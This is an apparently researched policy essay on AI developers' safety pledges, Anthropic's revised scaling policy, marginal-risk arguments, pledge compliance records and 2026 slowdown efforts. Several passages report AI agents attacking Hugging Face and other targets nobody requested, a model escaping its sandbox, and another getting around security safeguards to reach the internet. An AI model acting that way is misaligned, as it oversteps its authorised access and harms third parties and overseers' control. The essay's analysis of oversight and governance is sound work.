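Karnofsky's other reason is that the old policy put pressure on the people who assessed the models. Models above the next thresholds would have needed much stronger safeguards, such as security against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build these in time without a pause, potentially of years, or a slowdown with much the same effect. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, they could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that models had not yet crossed one,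 but doesn't think the staff's conclusions were unreasonable.

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. They became more positive after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They also valued the addition of risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals.

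They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third course because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

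Anthropic could also have kept the strong default, published the new reports, and let an outside body decide when the escape clause applied. Karnofsky objects to running the old and new systems together because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for safeguards they could build and another for safeguards they couldn't. That is a fair point about management, but it doesn't explain why the company itself should judge when a rival's conduct excuses it.

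Version 3.4 also keeps some of the incentive that Williams and Freund wanted to remove. If the industry's total risk is high, Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic would have to argue this more openly than before, but it would still gain by finding that its models add little risk.

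Later events give Karnofsky some support. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research, a conclusion that could have forced it to slow down or pause under the second version. A company may well be more willing to admit a danger when the admission has less serious consequences for it.

But the new system has not removed doubts about understatement. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than the factor of two its threshold requires. METR reviewed the unredacted report and much other private data, and according to Zinner, it calculated that Anthropic's own private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considered it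 plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Because the result was so close to the threshold, the outcome could depend on who made the assessment.

Anthropic lost trust even though it was honest about the change. Some people complained that it had let its promise appear more binding than it was, and they have less reason to rely on the new promises, which the company can also rewrite. Williams and Freund understand the complaint but largely accept Anthropic's reasons, and they think the company can regain trust only by following the new policy. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything comparable to its risk reports.

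Karnofsky argues that a company works harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable than towards standards its staff believe they can't meet. In the one early result, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a goal in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target date. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to do the same. The work was useful, and Anthropic did it without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it would reach it, and judged its own success.

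### Small additions to a rising total

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. A developer can keep the marginal risk of each release small while the total risk from all models grows very large. Suppose existing AI models create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and three developers take turns releasing new ones. Each follows a rule that no release may add more than one percentage point to that chance.

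| Models each developer has released | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Largest increase from a single release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 4% | 1 point |
| 2 | 7% | 1 point |
| 3 | 10% | 1 point |

Every release follows the rule, but the risk still ends up ten times as high. If the developers had instead agreed on a 5% ceiling, they would have had to stop after four releases.

The rule also lets a developer count the risk from its own earlier models as existing risk, even though it could withdraw those models. In the example, each developer counts two points this way before its third release. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which rules out counting its own models. But the risk from a rival's model may also be avoidable, if the rival released it only because Anthropic had just released one.

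Anthropic's reporting rules address part of this problem. The company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. Readers could then see that total rise from one report to the next. But the policy doesn't set a level of risk at which Anthropic would have to stop unconditionally.

Marginal reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a rival's freely available model already gives an attacker complete instructions for a weapon, filters on a second model may protect nobody from that attacker. Marginal reasoning is much weaker for accidents. Suppose each of six developers has an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is about 11.4% a year, and the sixth developer adds 1.8 percentage points of it, so its safeguards are worth nearly as much as they would be if the other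 five posed no risk.

An escape clause should specify the danger it covers. A rival's unfiltered chemistry model may justify relaxing a filter on the same chemistry, but it does not justify relaxing the controls that keep a company's own AI systems from sabotaging its research.

### What a pause would have signaled

Anthropic also gave up a way to warn people when it dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the risks serious, and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. It would be credible because a company that privately thought the danger was small would be unlikely to sacrifice months of revenue. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

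Karnofsky replies that the evidence may be too ambiguous for a pause to persuade anyone. A company can become unable to show that the risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections because it could not rule out that its models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Outsiders might have seen a pause during those months as a false alarm and paid less attention to the next warning.

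This is a good argument against an automatic pause at the first sign of doubt. It is a less convincing argument for waiting for compelling evidence, which may arrive only after a disaster or after rivals have equally dangerous models. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could someday be the best way for a company to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want a company to commit to it in advance.

The lower default has not prevented Anthropic from acting alone. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed a training run. A voluntary pause may reveal more about what a company's leaders believe than one required by a rule, but they can end it whenever they like without breaking a promise.

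### Fair shares and taking up the slack

A developer that is able to do more than its rivals might still ask why it should. Philosophers have discussed this mainly as a question about helping people in need. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that when many others who could help do nothing, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. On his view, if $200 from every well-off person would end a famine, someone who has given $200 has done enough, even if others gave nothing and people are still starving.

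Murphy limits the sacrifice required rather than the result, which matters for a company with careless competitors. Suppose full safeguards require a developer to sacrifice 3 points if all its rivals adopt them too, but 5 points if some don't, because customers leave for less restricted models. If the sacrifice rises in proportion to the level of protection, 3 points provide only 60% of full safeguards when some rivals don't adopt them. Applied to companies, Murphy's view would let the developer stop at 60%, but would not let it sacrifice less than 3 points just because its rivals sacrifice nothing. A matching pledge that lets a developer drop all safeguards when its rivals have none therefore falls short even of this fairly undemanding standard.

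Peter Singer rejects the idea that a person's duty is limited to their fair share. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he imagines ten adults who come across ten children drowning in a shallow pond. Five adults each rescue a child and the other five walk away. The rescuers have done their fair share, but almost everyone would think it wrong for them to leave the other five children in the water when another rescue is easy.

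Anja Karnein reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). She argues that the rescuers should settle any unfairness among themselves. Those who did extra may have a claim against those who walked away, but the children's claim to help is no weaker. On this view, a developer that works harder because a rival is careless can justly resent the rival or demand compensation from it, but can't use the unfairness as a reason to protect the public less.

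Murphy's defenders can answer that a duty with no limit could consume a person's whole life if enough people default. There is also a strategic problem, because a developer that openly promises to make up for every rival's neglect gives its rivals a reason to neglect more. A firm likewise has a reason to stay out of a pledge when it expects the other five firms to go ahead without it. The developer could make up for its rivals' neglect and still press for penalties against them, but it would be unwise to announce in advance that it will always make up for it.

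### When the harm falls on other people

The debate about fair shares concerns how much people should help with a problem they didn't cause. A developer's safeguards, by contrast, mostly stop its own products from hurting people. A trucking company must inspect its brakes even if its competitors don't, and even if inspections make its deliveries more expensive than theirs. If it can't afford working brakes, it has to keep its trucks off the road. Most people would say the same of a chemical plant, and it is hard to see why a company that builds a dangerous AI model should have more freedom.

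A small contribution is not much of an excuse either. In a 1975 example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, 100 armed bandits raid a village where each of the 100 residents has a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly robbed someone of a meal. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit has done, but everyone still goes hungry. Similarly, a developer whose model adds a fraction of a percentage point to a catastrophic risk shared by billions of people can't excuse itself by pointing out that no single person is much worse off because of it.

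Anthropic also argues that the public would be in more danger if a careful company stopped, because careless ones would take its place. If so, going ahead could be the lesser evil, as it can be right to divert a flood towards a few houses to save a town. But people who divert floods don't usually profit from it, whereas a developer's investors and staff collect much of the gain from going ahead. People who never agreed to the risk bear most of the harm. Anthropic has promised to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but its own executives decide this, and no one in the process speaks specifically for the people at risk.

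There is a case for giving outsiders a say in whether a rival's conduct excuses weaker safeguards. Anthropic leans this way in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it writes that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. Until there are bodies that can do this, a developer could at least let independent reviewers block its use of an escape clause, instead of only commenting on its reasons.

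The distinction between helping and harming also suggests which promises can reasonably depend on rivals. A developer might pay to train new evaluators, or share its safety tools, on condition that others contribute too, since these support a joint effort. It has much less excuse for making the safety of its own model conditional. Slowing down both helps others and avoids harm. It gives the whole industry more time for safety work, which the developer might fairly ask others to help provide, but it also holds back a model that could do harm by itself. If the developer can't make that model acceptably safe, its rivals' refusal to slow down doesn't justify imposing the risk.

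## How far AI companies have kept their joint pledges

If a developer ties its safeguards to those of its rivals, it needs to know how those rivals behave. The best public record of their behavior comes from the pledges companies have made together since 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, none conditional on what their rivals did, and intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

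*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 specific actions drawn from the text of the promises, such as setting up a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for an action if the researchers found evidence of it in material the company had published by the end of 2024, and no point otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and action, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

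The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13%. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The table breaks the scores down by promise. Apple counts only towards the last column.

| Promise | July 2023 group | September 2023 group | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 76% | 61% | 64% |
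| Research risks to society | 71% | 41% | 55% |
| Share safety information | 75% | 38% | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 57% | 21% | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 38% | 13% | 23% |

The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading because only eight of the companies build models that produce audio or images, and most of the others got full marks without having to do anything. Excluding this promise from the scoring lowers the average for all 16 companies to 47% and widens the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 28.

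The lowest score, for protecting model weights, is uncertain too. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Palantir gets full marks for this promise in the paper's detailed tables, but the introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. If zero is right, the average for this promise is 17%, the figure in the abstract, and no company in the September group scored above zero.

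### Why the second group scored lower

Both groups had at least 15 months between signing and scoring, so time does not explain the gap. Apple had only about five months, which may partly explain its low score.

Signing early doesn't seem to explain the July group's higher scores either. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the July group did well because of which companies were in it.

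Company size is also a poor explanation. Apple is one of the largest companies in the world, and Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce and Adobe could all have afforded what Anthropic did as a much smaller company.

Cost may have held back the smaller companies. In theory, later adopters might pay more because the first group could already have hired the few people who can test models for dangerous abilities. The red-teaming scores, 57% and 21%, fit this idea. But the gap is much wider for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which requires far less specialized help. Salesforce already had such a program and cited it as proof of compliance, but didn't get the point because it hadn't specified that the program covered its AI systems. Adding that sentence to a web page costs very little, so a shortage of evaluators can't be the main reason for the wider gap.

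Selection seems the most likely explanation. The White House began with frontier AI companies and wrote promises that suited them. It then offered much the same list to companies such as Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data, and Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the promises fit the first group's business practices better, and they recommend separate commitments for different types of company. A second wave of signatories may therefore look less compliant even if joining is no more burdensome for them than it was for the first.

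### What companies disclose and what they do

A low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of December 2024, whether or not the pledge covered it. The July promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time.

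The companies also never agreed to publish most of the evidence the researchers looked for. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. A company may guard its model weights well but not say how, because a description would help thieves. Others may have shared information with a government that they had no right to make public.

Vague wording made scoring harder. For example, the companies promised to "protect children" without specifying how much protection was enough. Meta got that point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, compared with about half if they had given out points at random at the rate in the final scores.

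A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. OpenAI had the best record in the study, which ended in 2024. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The scores can't show whether the company became less careful after 2024 or had weaknesses all along that its publications didn't reveal.

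Companies could remove some of this uncertainty with little effort. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that every signatory publish a similar report six months after signing. A company's own account still needs checking. For example, Meta said it had met its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond what was already public.

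### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments contain one promise that anyone can check, to publish a safety framework. The 16 original signatories were a more international group than the companies that signed the White House commitments. Nine had already signed those, and the other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

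The signatories had until the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. By the end of that month, at least ten of the original 16 had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was a draft, which it finalized in August. Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, have published frameworks too. In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories without a framework, and they appear to have faced no penalty.

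The more demanding promise is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds. It is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic made this promise in 2024, but its current policy sets no level of risk at which it must stop regardless of what its rivals do. This appears to conflict with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for competition, but nobody has the authority to rule on whether it is a breach.

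### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. SpaceX, which owns xAI, represents it in later White House statements.

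The companies made their promises in a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports that each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and to give the staff responsible enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. Outside auditors are to assess these controls, and an independent board committee is to review progress.

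The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists these dates. The last column covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had kept each promise.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
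| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether an auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Little, unless the company reports the meeting |

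The final promise is only to "aim" for a meeting, so a company could miss the date without breaking the promise. The administration may learn more than the public, but it has withheld similar information. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting models before release.

The White House announced no penalties for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start.

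Others were less impressed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm from AI would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, saw a loophole over who audits the auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

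None of the reported terms depends on what other companies do. Each signatory must hire an auditor by 31 December even if the other five don't, and there is no participation threshold. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 73% and 67% on their 2023 promises, are not among the six, but their absence doesn't release the signatories from their commitments.

In practice, the signatories may still treat the accord as conditional. They share the same deadlines, so in early January each company can see which of the others have announced an auditor. If several have not, a company that wants to delay its own January standards can do so without invoking an escape clause, because nobody will punish it. The threat of legislation could discourage such delays. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, although Duball notes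 that Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, contain fewer measurable commitments. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation arranged the confidential talks that followed and announced the principles in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. The foundation says they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

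It is unclear what the companies have agreed to. Citing the BBC, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories of ten principles, but the foundation's announcement mentions only participants who contributed to them. A company that misses the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor has plainly broken a promise, but it would be much harder to show that a company had been imprudent. Such principles may still influence what executives and the public expect, and they could be the basis for more specific promises later.

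### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

If the public-goods models are right, companies should keep the promises that also benefit them, and neglect those that mainly benefit others.

The 2023 promise on public reporting is a fairly clean test of the prediction, because a company can put everything the promise requires in the same document. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations, which can put customers off. The cost of running the evaluations may explain part of the difference, but that also fits the prediction. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

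The score for protecting model weights seems to contradict the prediction. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has strong reason to guard them, yet this promise had the lowest score. The likely explanation is that companies benefit from securing their weights but not from talking about it. If so, the scores are better evidence of which disclosures benefit companies than of which precautions do. Half of the companies also scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws. That result is harder to explain this way, because such rewards help a company fix its products and work better when more people know about them.

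Knowing that companies kept a promise also makes it easy to conclude that keeping it was in their interest. The accord allows a fairer test because most of its deadlines have yet to pass. If the prediction is right, the companies will announce auditors and roadmaps on time, since doing so takes little effort and reassures customers and investors, but they will limit what the auditors can see and set less demanding internal standards.

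### What companies would have done anyway

None of these data can show what the companies would have done without a pledge. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They also searched for actions dating back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did months before it signed. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4's risks that described tests by more than 50 outside experts. When the first seven companies signed that July, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* observed that they may already have been following most of the guidelines.

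Only a comparison with non-members showed how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had achieved. A similar study of AI companies would need to score signatories and non-signatories on the same actions, before and after the signing.

The deadline in the Seoul pledge probably affected when some companies published their safety frameworks, though that is a much smaller achievement than making their models safer. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. They might have written them eventually without the pledge, but it is unlikely that all three chose that month by chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, so the pledge can't have been the reason those frameworks existed.

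Microsoft and Amazon could serve as a comparison group for the accord's six signatories. If they hire auditors and set up board reviews as quickly as the signatories do, the accord probably made little difference. If they are slower, the accord may have mattered, but the signatories may also have been the companies already planning to act.

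## The 2026 attempts to slow AI development together

The White House Accord asks developers to monitor and audit their models, but not to build them more slowly. During 2026, several developers and many of their employees also called for slower development. Their statements and actions cover most of the pledge designs, although few are binding.

| Month | Who | Statement or action | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
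| June | Anthropic | Expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did | Conditional, with no stated number of developers |
| July | More than 1,200 employees of leading developers | Asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing | A request that binds no company |
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training | Action taken alone |
| September | Anthropic | Promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Unconditional |
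| September | OpenAI | Said it would do the same | Matching, for one practice |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed a training run, limited releases and adopted a 14-day wait | Actions taken alone |
| November | OpenAI | Proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's intelligence | A proposal for a joint pledge |

### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. The company thought this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, and that people might then lose control. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. If developers could verify one another's conduct, Anthropic wrote, "we expect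 that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

This is close to a conditional pledge, but it lacks several parts it would need to work. The word "expect" makes it a forecast of the company's own behavior, so Anthropic could change its mind without breaking a promise. It is also unclear how many developers have to join. If the condition means every developer near the frontier, one holdout in any country would release Anthropic. The company acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but left those questions for later research.

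Verification is the hardest part of a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can inspect each other, but added that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

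An article in Lawfare stressed that the offer was unusual because a market leader was publicly prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products. However, the offer required nothing of Anthropic at the time, because nobody could yet meet its condition. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the offer came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and that skeptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. Anthropic also promised to help build the verification systems. If it does, its offer will become harder to dismiss, because rivals will be able to accept it.

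OpenAI was not ready to join in June. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the company had argued for a different approach in a report published the day before Anthropic's.

The employees' statement in July addressed the missing verification more directly by asking the government to help build what a joint slowdown would need. Employees can't commit their companies to anything, but they have one advantage over outside inspectors because they would be among the first to notice if their own company kept training in secret.

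### OpenAI's pause after its own incidents

The first big slowdown of the year came from OpenAI's concerns about its own models, not from a pledge. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

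OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Neither delay depended on what rivals did. OpenAI had found problems in its own systems, and a developer that finds such problems has reason to stop whether or not others do.

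These delays are also some evidence about what a company loses by slowing down alone. On 17 November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's best public model. So OpenAI had not fallen out of the lead three months after its first pause. The effect on its next generation of models may take longer to appear.

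### One step alone and two together

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

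Amodei thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In his version of pacing, outside evaluators would confirm that companies had used the time to align and safeguard their models.

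His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

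Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it can take whatever its rivals do. Embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

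This unconditional promise could make conditional ones possible, because embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag that threatens pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The evaluators would have to be free to tell rivals, or at least a government, that a company had broken a commitment, because reporting only to the host company can improve its safety but can't reassure anyone else.

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps depend on governments and competitors. Amodei welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline may help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

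### What Anthropic did alone in November

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law to make these measures compulsory and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had decided that it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

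The third measure is an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by giving people some time to study each model before it helps build the next.

Amodei wants the law to initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it recommends for everyone. That gap is a rare numerical measure of how much restraint a developer thinks it can exercise if its rivals don't do the same.

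None of the three measures depends on what rivals do, and none is a lasting commitment. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That would be a different kind of conditional promise, because it would depend on the company's own opinion.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay changed. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether it might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier training schedule.

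### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and based the estimate on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The possible results ranged widely, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

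The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model will make research 10% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, researchers still do 42 days of work, but at the old speed. At the new speed, the same work would have taken about 38 days, so the company loses about four days.

A waiting period can have a larger effect because it applies to every new model, including later ones that speed up research much more. If a model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days, and waits for three such models in a row delay it by 21. The AI Futures Project's estimates for waits that apply throughout the period of rapid acceleration are also much higher than those for the training delay.

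| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this assumption generous. A company might otherwise argue that an update is too minor to count, and then release many of them.

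The group favors a much longer slowdown, so it may be inclined to find Anthropic's measures inadequate. Its figures also leave out part of the training delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. But the low estimate weakens Amodei's argument that the delay is a large sacrifice, because competitors gain less than six weeks on Anthropic if its research falls only a few days behind.

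### Pulling rivals up or letting them catch up

Amodei's theory of a race to the top predicts that rivals will copy a careful company. The best evidence from 2026 is OpenAI's response to the September essay. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the day the essay appeared that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would match the commitment on evaluators. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought maintaining confidence in US companies justified them. OpenAI had preferred a different approach in June.

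OpenAI may have decided to slow down for reasons other than Anthropic's example, however. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it had announced a slowdown almost four weeks before Amodei's essay. Both companies were reacting to the same incident. Anthropic's example more plausibly explains the particular measure OpenAI adopted, since Altman explicitly offered to match Anthropic's, than OpenAI's new interest in slowing down.

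When Amodei announced the November measures, OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a proposal for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want developers to agree on those limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up. This goal is more ambitious than a six-week delay, but the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to do anything until others agree.

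Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which Amodei says encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. Google also took part in the talks on a joint testing body. These efforts might help the companies verify a slowdown later, but they don't require any of the three to slow down.

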